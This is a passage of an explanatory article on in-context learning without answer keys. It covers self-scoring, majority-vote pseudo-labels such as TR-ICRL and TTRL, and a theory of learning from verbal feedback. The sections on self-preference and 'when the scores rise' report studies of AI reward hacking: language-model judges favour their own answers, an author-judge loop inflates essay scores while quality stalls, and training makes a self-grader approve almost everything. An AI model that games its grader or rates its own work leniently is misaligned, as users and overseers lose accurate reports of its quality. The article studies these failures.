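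The paper also reports gains on AIME and HMMT, a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. On HMMT, Qwen3-32B without its reasoning mode rose from 9.1% to 33.3%, compared with 16.7% for Self-Refine. However, these results don't show whether a model can score its own answers, because the rewards came from a separate reward model. According to the appendix, Song and colleagues chose that model because it gave a more detailed signal than checking the answer against the answer key.

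### Is judging easier than answering?

Song and colleagues expected self-scoring to work because of a common belief that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one. They also expected its best possible results to be worse than those from outside feedback.

The belief is clearly true for a finished attempt at Game of 24. In the first step, the player picks one of 6 pairs of numbers and combines it in one of up to 6 ways (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), which gives up to 36 options. The second step has up to 3 × 6 = 18 options and the third has up to 6, so there are up to 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 complete attempts. Checking one of them takes three calculations.

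Grading an unfinished attempt is harder. After the first step, the grader has to work out whether any of the 18 × 6 = 108 possible continuations leads to 24. That is a smaller version of the puzzle, so a model that could do it reliably would be close to solving the whole puzzle. Judging therefore has the smallest advantage over answering at the first step, where a good score would save the most wasted effort.

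In other tasks, judging an answer can require the same knowledge as producing it. A model that leaves out the multiples of 10 in the earlier counting problem may well leave them out again when it grades the answer. Likewise, a model that confuses two diseases can't catch a wrong diagnosis by rereading it.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) studied how models judge answers to tasks they have failed themselves. Earlier researchers had shown that a model often votes for its own wrong answer over another model's correct one. The model may be guessing because it doesn't know the right answer, but many took these votes as evidence that models favor their own work.

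To separate the two explanations, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Let s(own) be the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer over the better one, and s(other) the same probability for the other model's wrong answer. The difference, s(own) − s(other), measures how much the judge favors an answer because it is its own.

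They applied this test to data from four earlier studies, and about half of the results lost their statistical significance. For the Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval questions, where a panel of three other language models decided which answer was better, the averages were:

| Weights | Votes for the judge's own worse answer | Difference from votes for another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
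| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model's votes were close to chance, whether or not it had written the answer. Larger models cast fewer wrong votes, but a larger share of those votes came from favoring their own answers. For the largest model, that share was over half.

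In ICRL, a model can give its own bad attempt a good score either because it is guessing whether the answer is right or because it favors its own work. These problems need different solutions, since another model of similar ability could grade without that bias but might be just as unsure about the right answer.

### Do models favor their own work?

Models can be too lenient with their own answers even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve models to judge whether programs would pass particular tests, and ran the programs to get the true results. They measured how often each judge marked a failed test as passed. They divided this rate for the judge's own programs by its average rate for programs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

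Most of the ratios were above 1. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5, even though 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct overall. GPT-5 rarely marked a failed test as passed, but when it did, the program was much more likely to be its own. A model can therefore be accurate on average and still judge its own work poorly, and self-scoring involves only its own work.

Part of this excess could arise because a model that misreads a problem will write a program that fits its misreading, and may then judge the program by the same misreading. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remained when they controlled for problem difficulty and judge quality. The effect was much weaker on instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas, and there it was statistically significant for only two of the twelve models.

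The direction of the bias also varies. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that 8 favored their own output, 9 disfavored it and 3 were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavored its own output the most, although it was lenient with its own programs in the study by Pombal and colleagues. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which compares judges with human raters in several languages, found that most judges favored their own output or that of related models more than people did. Subtracting a fixed amount from the scores models give themselves isn't safe, because the right correction depends on the model and the task.

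Hiding who wrote an answer only partly reduces a model's preference for its own answers. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, replaced a few words in each answer with synonyms, which made judges less likely to prefer their own. When they removed differences in style more thoroughly, the preference returned. They suggest that models can recognize their own work at several levels of meaning, not just by its wording.

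A panel of judges also helps. In the tests on checkable instructions, Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among five models from different families. The vote was at least as accurate as the individual judges and less biased, but some bias remained. Most of the benefit came from including accurate judges, and less from mixing families. Giving the judge more time to reason didn't reduce its self-preference on these instructions. The judge was considerably more biased when asked to compare its own answer directly with another model's than when asked to check each requirement.

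### When the scores rise and the essays don't improve

So far, the grader has judged each answer once. In ICRL, the author keeps trying for a higher grade, so it can exploit any weakness in the grader, even if neither role intends to cheat.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 23 human-written personal essays for college applications. In each round, a model acting as judge gave comments and scores from 1 to 10, and the same model acting as author rewrote the essay. After five rounds, the researchers compared the model's scores with those of human graders, who used the same written criteria. Three people graded each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

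With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. As the rewriting went on, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones, and the human scores fell in the last round. Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking, meaning that the score rises while the quality it should measure stays the same or gets worse. Judge and human scores kept rising together only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, such as depth and style, human scores stopped improving or fell after the first rewrite.

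An example in the paper's appendix shows how this can happen. The essay is about a student who learns to lead a school speaking team. The averages are for the judge's scores on five criteria:

| Version | Main changes | Score for details | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 5 | 5.8 |
| First rewrite | Same events in different words | 8 | 7.6 |
| Second rewrite | Stronger words in the opening, two general sentences about leadership at the end | 9 | 8.6 |
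| Third rewrite | None | 7 | 8.0 |

The judge's first feedback was that the essay lacked vivid sensory descriptions. After the first rewrite, its feedback listed them as a strength, although the wind, rain and muddy water had all been in the original. The third rewrite left the text unchanged, but its score for details fell from 9 to 7. Self-given scores therefore change partly at random, and an author that tries to explain such a change may learn something false.

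Pan and colleagues found that letting the judge see the earlier rounds made a large difference to its scores. When the same model graded each version in a fresh context, without the earlier drafts and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The problem therefore wasn't simply that GPT-3.5 was a bad judge of essays.

They then varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. When the judge and the author both saw one round, or both saw three, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so a longer history alone wasn't enough to cause inflation. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the judge and the author to misinterpret the criteria in the same way. The inflation was also weaker with GPT-4, and the human scores for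 its essays were rising again in the later rounds. Both models are now old, and with only 23 starting essays, the exact effect of each setting is uncertain.

This is reassuring for Song and colleagues, because their grader was given only the new passage and the reference paragraph, not earlier attempts or scores. However, their author received up to 50 scores, compared with five rounds in the essay study, so it had more chances to learn what the grader scored highly. In creative writing, the coherence scores kept rising when Song and colleagues added another 50 attempts. Without human ratings, we can't tell how much of that rise was real improvement.

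*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, argues that the quality of the evaluator limits how far any system can improve itself. It cites research on learned reward models in which true quality first rose and then fell as optimization continued. A harness that scores itself might therefore get better results by stopping early than by using every available attempt, but it would need some outside check to determine when to stop.

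### Splitting the grade into smaller checks

Replacing a single grade with a checklist can make a model's scores of its own answers less noisy. If a user asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", the model can check each requirement separately. A response that meets two of the three gets a reward of 2/3.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) shows when grading with a checklist helps. A single yes-or-no verdict can have a variance of up to 1/4. If a checklist has K items and the grader's errors on them are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K), so with eight items it is at most 1/32.

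But a longer checklist doesn't correct a grader that is consistently too lenient. If the grader wrongly approves 30% of failed items, a response that fails every item will get an average reward of 0.3, however long the list is. Partial credit can also be misleading when only complete success counts, since a program that meets nine of its ten requirements may still be useless.

Dash and colleagues used these scores to retrain models. Self-scoring can fail more severely in this setting. When the same weights write and grade the answers, an update can increase the reward by making the grader more lenient instead of improving the answers. In one run, the share of instructions the model followed correctly fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues attribute this pattern to the grader approving almost every answer.

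In ICRL the weights are fixed, so the grader can't change in this way. If it also grades each attempt in a fresh context, it will apply the same standard to the fiftieth attempt as to the first. That standard may still be wrong, and the model writing the attempts can learn to meet it without doing the task well. Dash and colleagues reduced the inflation in training partly by giving the grader labeled examples of correct verdicts. A user could put such examples in the grader's prompt, but someone would first have to know which verdicts were correct.

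## Can agreement among answers stand in for the right answer?

A harness can reward agreement among several answers instead of asking the model to grade its own work. This often works because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. If eight people add up a long bill, those who add correctly will get the same total, while the others will probably each get a different one.

Suppose a question has only two possible answers and each attempt is right 60% of the time. A majority vote among 9 independent attempts is right 73% of the time, and a vote among 65 is right about 95% of the time. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the same votes are right 27% and about 5% of the time. With more possible answers, the right one can win with far less than half the votes, as long as no single wrong answer is more common.

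### Practicing on similar questions

TR-ICRL, the method from Jiang and colleagues, uses such votes as rewards in the context. Before answering the user's question, the model practices on similar questions that have no answer key:

1. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, finds the N questions most similar to the user's.
2. The harness opens eight separate contexts, and the model answers the first practice question once in each.
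3. The most common of the eight answers becomes the pseudo-label. The harness breaks ties at random.
4. In each context, the harness adds "Well done! Your answer is correct" if the answer matches the pseudo-label. Otherwise it says that the answer is wrong and asks for the reason.
5. The model writes a response to this verdict in each context, either confirming its reasoning or trying to correct it.
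6. The question, answer, verdict and response stay in the context, and the model moves on to the next practice question.
7. After N practice questions, the model answers the user's question once in each of the eight contexts. A final vote picks the answer.

For example, a user might ask the earlier question of how many numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. A good practice question would be how many numbers from 1 to 150 are divisible by neither 3 nor 5. The answer is 150 − 50 − 30 + 10 = 80, and a model that doesn't add back the multiples of 15 gets 70.

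Suppose the correct answer is 80. If five contexts answer 80 and three answer 70, the harness prompts the three to look for a mistake. The model may then notice the missing 10 and avoid the same error on the user's question. If five answer 70 and three answer 80, the harness responds with praise to the five wrong answers and prompts the three correct contexts to explain a mistake they didn't make.

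The model never gets a reward for an answer to the user's question, so it has to apply what it learned from the practice questions. Each context also contains only its own answers, and the verdict doesn't show which answer won, so after a "wrong" verdict the model has to find the right answer by itself. The models that Monea and colleagues tested learned little from such verdicts, but they had to answer without written reasoning, whereas TR-ICRL allows it.

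### Results on mathematics and medicine

Jiang and colleagues tried between 1 and 10 practice questions. These are some of the accuracies they report, in percent:

| Model | Test | Model alone | With TR-ICRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | 7.90 | 18.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2025 | 6.88 | 14.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AMC | 34.80 | 55.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | AMC | 62.82 | 94.09 |
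| Llama3.1-8B | MedXpertQA | 13.20 | 18.04 |

AMC has 83 problems from an easier American mathematics competition. MedXpertQA has hard medical questions with ten options each, so Llama3.1-8B alone did only slightly better than guessing.

The gain on MedQA, an easier medical test, is unclear. The abstract gives a relative gain of 21.23% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama3.1-8B, the introduction gives 21.22% and the results section gives 26.43%.

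More practice didn't always help. Accuracy tended to decline in the later steps, and with 6 or 10 practice questions Qwen3-8B did worse on AMC than it did without the method. Jiang and colleagues suggest that old answers, verdicts and corrections, some of which contradict each other, distract the model as they fill up the context. They don't give a rule for choosing the number of practice questions, and finding the best number by comparing accuracy would require an answer key.

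Accuracy also fell when the researchers picked practice questions at random or chose those least similar to the user's question. It was usually lowest when they used medical questions to practice for mathematics, or the reverse. The method worked best when the most similar question came last, just before the user's question. These tests show that relevant practice helps, but they don't isolate the effect of the rewards. The model might benefit just as much from working through similar questions without any verdicts.

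The practice questions came from the same test as the user's question. This doesn't leak answers, but someone with a single question would first have to find a collection of similar ones. The published algorithm also has no step that removes the user's question from the collection. If it stayed in, it would be its own closest match, and the model would practice on the question it had to answer.

### How much of the gain comes from the rewards?

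The scores for Qwen2.5-7B alone may come from a different model. Jiang and colleagues say they used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions. But their scores of 7.9 on AIME 2024 and 34.8 on AMC are exactly those that Zuo and colleagues report for the version without this training. Two other papers measured the Instruct version:

| Source and model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 |
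|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, model alone | 7.9 | 6.9 | 34.8 | about 61 |
| Jiang and colleagues, TR-ICRL | 18.8 | 14.4 | 55.3 | about 71 |
| Zuo and colleagues, without instruction training | 7.9 | – | 34.8 | 60.5 |
| Lin and colleagues, Instruct | 18.1 | 6.4 | 43.6 | 77.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, Instruct | 12.2 | 6.1 | 43.1 | 74.0 |

The figures in the last two rows come from *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) and from Wang and colleagues. Against these figures, TR-ICRL gains about 12 points on AMC instead of 20, and between 1 and 7 points on AIME 2024 instead of 11. Its gain on AIME 2025 hardly changes. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it does worse than the model alone.

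These comparisons are rough because the papers used different prompts and sampling settings. The prompts also differed within the TR-ICRL study, where the model was asked to reason step by step with TR-ICRL but only to give a final answer in a box without it.

The final vote is another possible source of the gain. TR-ICRL submits the most common of eight answers, which would often be more accurate than a single answer even if the model had learned nothing from the practice. Measuring the effect of practice would require comparing TR-ICRL with a plain majority vote on the user's question, using the same amount of computation.

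It is unclear whether their comparison table includes such a vote. One row reports Best-of-N with 16 answers, and the appendix names a reward model for this method but also says that a majority vote picked the final answer. With one practice question, TR-ICRL scored 71.0% on MATH-500 and 53.0% on AMC, compared with 69.6% and 43.4% for Best-of-N. The differences are 7 problems out of 500 and 8 out of 83, from a single run on each test. TR-ICRL also beat Self-Refine on both tests and Reflexion on MATH-500, but Reflexion did better on AMC.

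For each practice question, the model generates eight answers and eight responses to the verdicts. It then generates eight answers to the user's question, so N practice questions require 16N + 8 generations in total. That is 24 for one practice question and 168 for ten. The model also has to read a longer context at each step. On AMC, most of the benefit came from the first practice question, since accuracy was already 53.0% with one practice question and the highest reported figure is 55.3%.

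Jiang and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-7B with one practice question beat Qwen2.5-72B using similar compute. The larger model scored 62.1% on MATH-500 and 41.1% on AMC, but it had only two attempts per problem, with a majority vote to choose between them. Voting between two answers does not raise expected accuracy. If the answers agree, the vote changes nothing, and if they disagree, the harness picks one at random. A model that is right with probability p therefore gets a correct result with probability p² + ½ · 2p(1 − p) = p, the same as with one attempt.

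### Lucky rewards

On AIME 2024, the pseudo-labels for the practice questions were right only 16.56% of the time, but 71.71% of the rewards were right. On AIME 2025, the figures were 20.00% and 73.33%. Jiang and colleagues call this effect "lucky reward" and use it to explain why the method works on hard problems.

Suppose the right answer is 25 and the model's eight answers are 12, 12, 15, 18, 20, 21, 30 and 31. The pseudo-label is 12. The harness adds a "correct" verdict to the two contexts containing 12 and a "wrong" verdict to the other six. Those six verdicts are accurate, because none of the six answers is 25. Reward accuracy is therefore six in eight, even though the pseudo-label is wrong.

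The effect depends on the mistakes being different. If the model answers 12 all eight times, every reward is wrong. When the pseudo-label is wrong, reward accuracy on that question is

1 − m − c,

where m is the share of attempts that gave the winning wrong answer and c is the share that gave the right answer and lost. When the pseudo-label is right, all the rewards are right.

On AIME 2024, the vote was right on 16.56% of questions, which contributed 16.56 points to the total reward accuracy. The remaining 55.15 points came from the 83.44% of questions where the vote was wrong. About 66% of the rewards on those questions were still right. For the other third, the harness marked a wrong answer as correct or a correct answer as wrong.

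### Why reward accuracy is misleading

On a hard test, a harness can beat a reward accuracy of 71.71% with the uninformative strategy of calling every answer wrong. Qwen2.5-7B answered 7.9% of AIME 2024 questions correctly on its own and 18.77% with TR-ICRL. If its practice answers were right between 8% and 19% of the time, calling them all wrong would have been accurate between 81% and 92% of the time.

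Zuo and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At the start of training on AIME 2024, 37% of the pseudo-labels and 92% of the rewards were right. The model answered only 12.9% of the questions correctly, so marking every answer wrong would have been right about 87% of the time. The vote was about five points better than that.

Both groups note that rewards can be more accurate when the model is weaker, mostly because a weak model gives few correct answers, so marking an answer wrong is nearly always correct. If a model gives eight different wrong answers, the random tie-break rewards one of them and the other seven are correctly marked wrong, so reward accuracy is seven in eight. But those rewards can't point the model to the right answer, because none of its attempts contained it.

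A better measure compares how often the harness says "correct" after right answers and after wrong ones:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

J is the true-positive rate, the share of right answers that get a reward of 1, minus the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that get a reward of 1. If J is 1, the rewards are perfect. If J is 0, right and wrong answers are equally likely to get a reward of 1, so the model can't learn from the rewards which answers are right. If J is negative, wrong answers are more likely than right ones to get a reward of 1.

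Suppose the answer is still 25, but the eight attempts are 12, 12, 15, 18, 20, 21, 25 and 30:

| How the harness gives rewards | Reward accuracy | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 8/8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always "wrong" | 7/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 5/8 | 0 | 2/7 | −0.29 |

The vote judges most of the answers correctly, but it marks two wrong answers as right and the only correct one as wrong. Whenever a wrong answer wins and a correct answer loses, the vote makes both kinds of error, so J is negative for that question. When the right answer wins, J is 1 as long as some of the other answers are wrong. Whether the vote helps on average therefore depends heavily on how often it picks the right answer, and lucky rewards don't change that frequency.

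The published figures don't determine J for TR-ICRL. If 7.9% of the practice answers on AIME 2024 were right, a reward accuracy of 71.71% could mean a J anywhere from −0.22, if the harness rejected every right answer, to 0.69, if it accepted every one. J is probably positive, because the vote picked the right answer on about one question in six, and the harness accepted all the right answers to those questions.

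Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show why J matters when rewards change the model's weights. In their simplest case, every answer is either good or bad, and p is the probability that the model gives a bad one. Training changes p at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the model sometimes gives good answers and sometimes bad ones. If J is positive, p therefore falls toward 0, and errors in the rewards only make this slower. If J is negative, p rises toward 1. In an experiment on Python problems, the researchers added errors to the rewards, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B rose or fell depending on the sign of J, as the equation predicts.

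The equation doesn't apply to ICRL, where the weights stay fixed. A verdict in the context might also help for reasons J doesn't capture. For example, being told "wrong" could make the model check its work more carefully. In a test by Jiang and colleagues, even spurious rewards gave better results than no method. But J does measure whether a model could use the verdicts to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

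### What happens when the majority is wrong?

The best evidence on wrong majorities comes from test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which uses the same kind of vote to retrain the model. All the results in this part come from methods that change the model's weights, so they show how voted rewards can fail but not how much harm such rewards would do in context.

TTRL can work very well. After Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, its single answers were more than 20 points more accurate than a vote among 16 answers from the original model. On MATH-500, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on voted answers worked nearly as well as training it on the correct ones. One reason is that the harness takes a new vote after each update, so the pseudo-labels can improve along with the model.

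The gains depend on what the model can already do. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into five levels of difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each separately. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest problems and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. They suggest that the model didn't know enough to learn from the harder problems.

Training can also make a model worse. Wang and colleagues used TTRL on five models and six tests, and 3 of the 30 runs collapsed. On the mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 72.4% to 76.1%, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 10.9%. The researchers reported results from the end of training rather than the best point along the way, because someone without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop.

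He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that training a model on rewards it produces itself, such as votes among its answers or measures of its confidence, first raises accuracy and then lowers it for many kinds of reward. They argue that these rewards all strengthen the model's existing preferences, which helps if the model is usually right when it is confident and hurts otherwise. The timing of the collapse depended more on the model than on the details of the method, and training on small sets of questions could prevent the collapse.

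The decline happens partly because training makes the answers more alike, which removes the lucky rewards. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with TTRL. Reward accuracy fell from about 95% to about 80%, even though about 70% of the pseudo-labels remained correct. When the majority answer was wrong, the model gave it more often than before, so more wrong answers earned a reward.

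Lin and colleagues followed individual problems during TTRL. Across three models and two tests, 44.5% of the problems were solvable from the start and remained so. Only 0.7% went from unsolvable to solvable, and accuracy fell on 21.6% that were solvable at first. Most of the benefit therefore came from making the models more consistent on problems they could already solve.

Lin and colleagues also looked at problems that the model ended up getting wrong. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the right answer initially won the vote on these problems about 58% of the time, but by the last third of training it almost never did. They call the early period, when the right answer can still win, the correct-answer extinction window. The end of this window shows up in the flip rate, the share of problems whose winning answer changes from one training step to the next. The flip rate rises while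 answers compete and falls once one dominates. A harness can measure it without an answer key, but a low flip rate alone doesn't show whether the dominant answer is right.

The exact size of the damage is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. It reports that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy fell on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, by an average of about 63 points, and that almost no other problems improved much. Those changes would lower average accuracy by over 30 points, but the main results show a rise from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two sets of figures may come from different points in training.

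When a model learns in context, a wrong vote can't change it permanently, but a milder version of the same problem could occur within a single TR-ICRL run. If the harness gives positive feedback on a faulty method on the first practice question, the model may use that method again on the second, where the method could win the vote by a larger margin. Clearing the context would end this loop, but the user's question comes before then.

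### Can the vote be repaired?

Many fixes to TTRL try to give less weight to uncertain votes. *MS-TTRL* (2026) lists several types, including filters based on confidence and methods that use the whole distribution of answers instead of only the winner. One method of the second type, which He and colleagues describe as a soft majority vote, groups answers with the same meaning and rewards each answer by its group's share of the attempts. For the answers 12, 12, 15, 18, 20, 21, 30 and 31, each 12 would get a reward of 2/8 and each of the others 1/8. An ordinary majority vote would give each 12 a reward of 1 and the others 0, as if 12 were certain to be correct.

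Wang and colleagues keep the winning answer but adjust how strongly the model learns from it. When only a small share of attempts agree, they make the update more cautious by relying more on comparisons that the model already gets right. Their method matched or beat the best of three earlier methods in 24 of 30 cases. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) treats an answer as correct only if it passes a strict threshold, and also uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers.

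TTRL-Guard, from Lin and colleagues, tries to intervene before the model stops giving the right answer. While the winning answer to a problem keeps changing, the method reduces the rewards and gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes. If one answer later dominates a problem that used to be contested, the method skips some of the updates on that problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 45.5% accuracy over four tests with TTRL-Guard, compared with 42.3% with ordinary TTRL.

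Some of these ideas would be easy to try in context. The harness could write "6 of 8 attempts agree with you" instead of "correct", or give no verdict when the vote is close. Jiang and colleagues consider their yes-or-no reward too crude and propose adding measures of the model's uncertainty. But if all eight attempts make the same mistake, the vote is unanimous, and none of these methods would detect the error.

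CoVerRL tries to catch cases where the most common answer is wrong by having the model that produced the answers check the reasoning behind it. CoVerRL samples up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer, and the model judges each one as correct or incorrect. If half or fewer pass, CoVerRL drops the question from that round of training. It also trains the model to check solutions, treating those with the most common answer as correct and those with the least common answer as incorrect.

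For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this checker initially caught about 22% of the incorrect solutions. By the end of training, it caught nearly 50% while rejecting only about 5% of the correct ones. The share of correct pseudo-labels rose from 75% to 88%. Simply dropping questions with a weak majority helped at first, but stopped helping as the model's answers became more alike.

This repair would be hard to transfer to ICRL because the checker has to improve through training. When the researchers kept the checking step but stopped training the model to check, first-attempt accuracy averaged 33.4% over four tests, compared with 36.9% for the full method and 33.1% for ordinary TTRL. So, at least for this small model, checking its own majority answers barely helped without that training.

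Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, and two essays or treatment plans are rarely identical. *MS-TTRL* describes a related problem with questions that have several correct answers. If a user asks for a number divisible by both 4 and 6, five attempts may give 12 and three may give 24. The harness would then reject three correct answers, even though the vote picked a correct one.

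## When do comments in words contain enough information to replace a reward?

Comments can be used for answers that a program can't compare, such as essays and treatment plans. They can also be more useful than a score like 6 out of 10, because a comment such as "The argument is sound, but the second example contradicts it" shows where the problem is. But the model first has to work out what a comment implies about the quality of this attempt and others it might make.

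*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026; first released in June 2025) gives a theory of when comments can replace a reward. In this theory, every action has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the learner sees only a comment after each attempt. The learner still aims for low regret, measured in the hidden rewards.

### Hypotheses instead of scores

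In this theory, the learner uses comments to choose among *hypotheses*. A hypothesis is a text that describes the task well enough to determine the reward of every action and the comments each action would get. For film recommendations, it might begin with "this user likes short comedies". One hypothesis is true, but the learner doesn't know which.

The learner has two tools:

- The reward mapping turns a hypothesis into rewards. If the user likes short comedies, an 80-minute comedy should earn a high reward and a three-hour war film a low one.
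- The hypothesis verifier checks a hypothesis against a comment. It gives a penalty of 0 if they are compatible and a higher penalty, up to 1, if they aren't. A penalty of 0 doesn't mean that the hypothesis is true, only that this comment doesn't contradict it.

The reward of action a is r_h(a) if hypothesis h is true, and the penalty for h is ℓ(a, o, h) when action a receives comment o. The estimated reward of action a is r_h(a) for a hypothesis h that still fits the comments.

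The paper illustrates the verifier with a coin that lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. These are the three hypotheses. The player guesses heads or tails and hears "match" or "miss". The penalty is 1 if the comment would be impossible under the hypothesis and 0 otherwise. If the player guesses heads and hears "match", then

ℓ(heads, match, 0) = 1, ℓ(heads, match, 0.1) = 0 and ℓ(heads, match, 0.5) = 0.

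The match rules out a coin that never lands heads. This verifier can never tell the other two hypotheses apart, because both comments are possible under each. A richer comment, such as "miss, and this coin lands tails far more often than heads", would also count against a heads probability of 0.5, but only if the verifier can use the extra words.

Comments can be wrong or vague, so the theory doesn't require the true hypothesis h* to fit every one. It requires *unbiased feedback*, which means that for every action a and every other hypothesis h,

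E[ℓ(a, o, h*)] ≤ E[ℓ(a, o, h)],

where E is the average over the comments that the action might receive. An occasional misleading comment does no lasting harm. But suppose a user says "too long" whenever a film bores them. The comments will then keep favoring the hypothesis that the user wants shorter films, and collecting more of them won't help. A majority vote has the same weakness when the model's most common answer is wrong.

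### How much does one comment settle?

The main example in the paper is a solution with several reasoning steps, where each step comes from a fixed list of options and only one sequence is right. With five steps and ten options for each, this is like guessing a five-digit code. Suppose the code is 17302 and the first guess is 12345:

| What the comment contains | Example | Order of difficulty | Most wrong guesses a careful learner needs |
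|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole answer is right | "Wrong" | 10⁵ = 100,000 | 99,999 |
| The place of the first mistake | "The first mistake is in the second digit" | 10 × 5 = 50 | 45 |
| A correction of the first mistake | "The second digit should be 7" | 5 | 5 |
| The full solution | "The code is 17302" | 1 | 1 |

If the learner hears only "right" or "wrong", each wrong guess rules out one code, and finding the right one takes about 50,000 guesses on average. If the learner is told where the first mistake is, it can solve the digits in order, with at most nine wrong guesses for each. With corrections, the learner fixes at least one digit after every wrong guess. For example, if the code is 17302, the learner would guess 12345, 17345, 17305 and then 17302.

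The third column gives the order of the *transfer eluder dimension*, which measures how many attempts can still reveal something new about the rewards. It extends the eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013 for learning from rewards.

Comments on some actions can reveal the reward of an action the learner hasn't tried. For example, a learner told that the first mistake in 12345 is in the second digit knows that 12999 is wrong too, which it wouldn't know if told only "wrong". The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which the comments on earlier actions never reveal the reward of the next one.

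To make this exact, let D(a; h, h′) be the extra average penalty that h gets on action a when h′ is true, compared with the best-fitting hypothesis. For a tolerance ε, the earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ settle the reward of a if every pair of hypotheses with

D(a₁; h, h′) + … + D(aₙ; h, h′) ≤ ε²

also has |r_h(a) − r_h′(a)| ≤ ε. In other words, any two hypotheses that the comments can't tell apart must predict nearly the same reward for a. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence without a settled action, for some tolerance of at least ε.

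Random comments give no information about the reward, so their dimension is infinite. Now suppose the task is to set 20 switches correctly. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible settings, and a learner that hears only "right" or "wrong" may have to try nearly all of them. If the comment instead identifies every wrong switch, the dimension is 1, because the learner can correct all its mistakes after one attempt.

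Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, found that more informative comments had a similar effect in the code-breaking game Mastermind. Their method, TRACE, looks for hidden requirements by proposing and testing them one at a time. In one version, TRACE learns only whether a comment contradicts the requirements it is testing. In the other, it also learns the name of a requirement that the guess violated. The researchers kept the number of true requirements at three and increased the number of candidates from 9 to 60. Without names, the average number of tests rose from 9.1 to 50.8, and the success rate fell from 100% to 74%. With names, the average rose from 3.9 to 18.1, and the success rate stayed at 99% or higher.

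We can calculate the transfer eluder dimension in an artificial example, but Xu and colleagues say we can't when a language model interprets the comments. The measure can therefore help explain why some comments are more useful than others, but a user can't calculate it to predict how many comments a real task will need.

### When comments are no harder to learn from than rewards

Comments are provably no harder to learn from than rewards if they expose every difference in reward. For some constant C, every action a and every pair of hypotheses must satisfy

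(r_h(a) − r_h′(a))² ≤ C · D(a; h, h′).

Xu and colleagues call such feedback discriminative. If a hypothesis is wrong about how good an action is, the comments on that action must count against it, and a bigger error must lead to a bigger penalty. This holds, for example, if each comment includes an honest star rating and the verifier compares it with the rating the hypothesis predicts.

Suppose the penalties are multiplied by C, and the reward of a new action a is still unsettled after some comments. Then there are two hypotheses whose total penalty difference on the earlier actions is at most ε², but whose predicted rewards for a differ by more than ε. By the inequality, the squared differences between their rewards on the earlier actions also add up to at most ε². A learner that saw those rewards couldn't tell the hypotheses apart either, so a would be unsettled for it too. Every sequence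 that counts toward the transfer eluder dimension therefore also counts toward the ordinary eluder dimension, so the ordinary dimension is at least as large.

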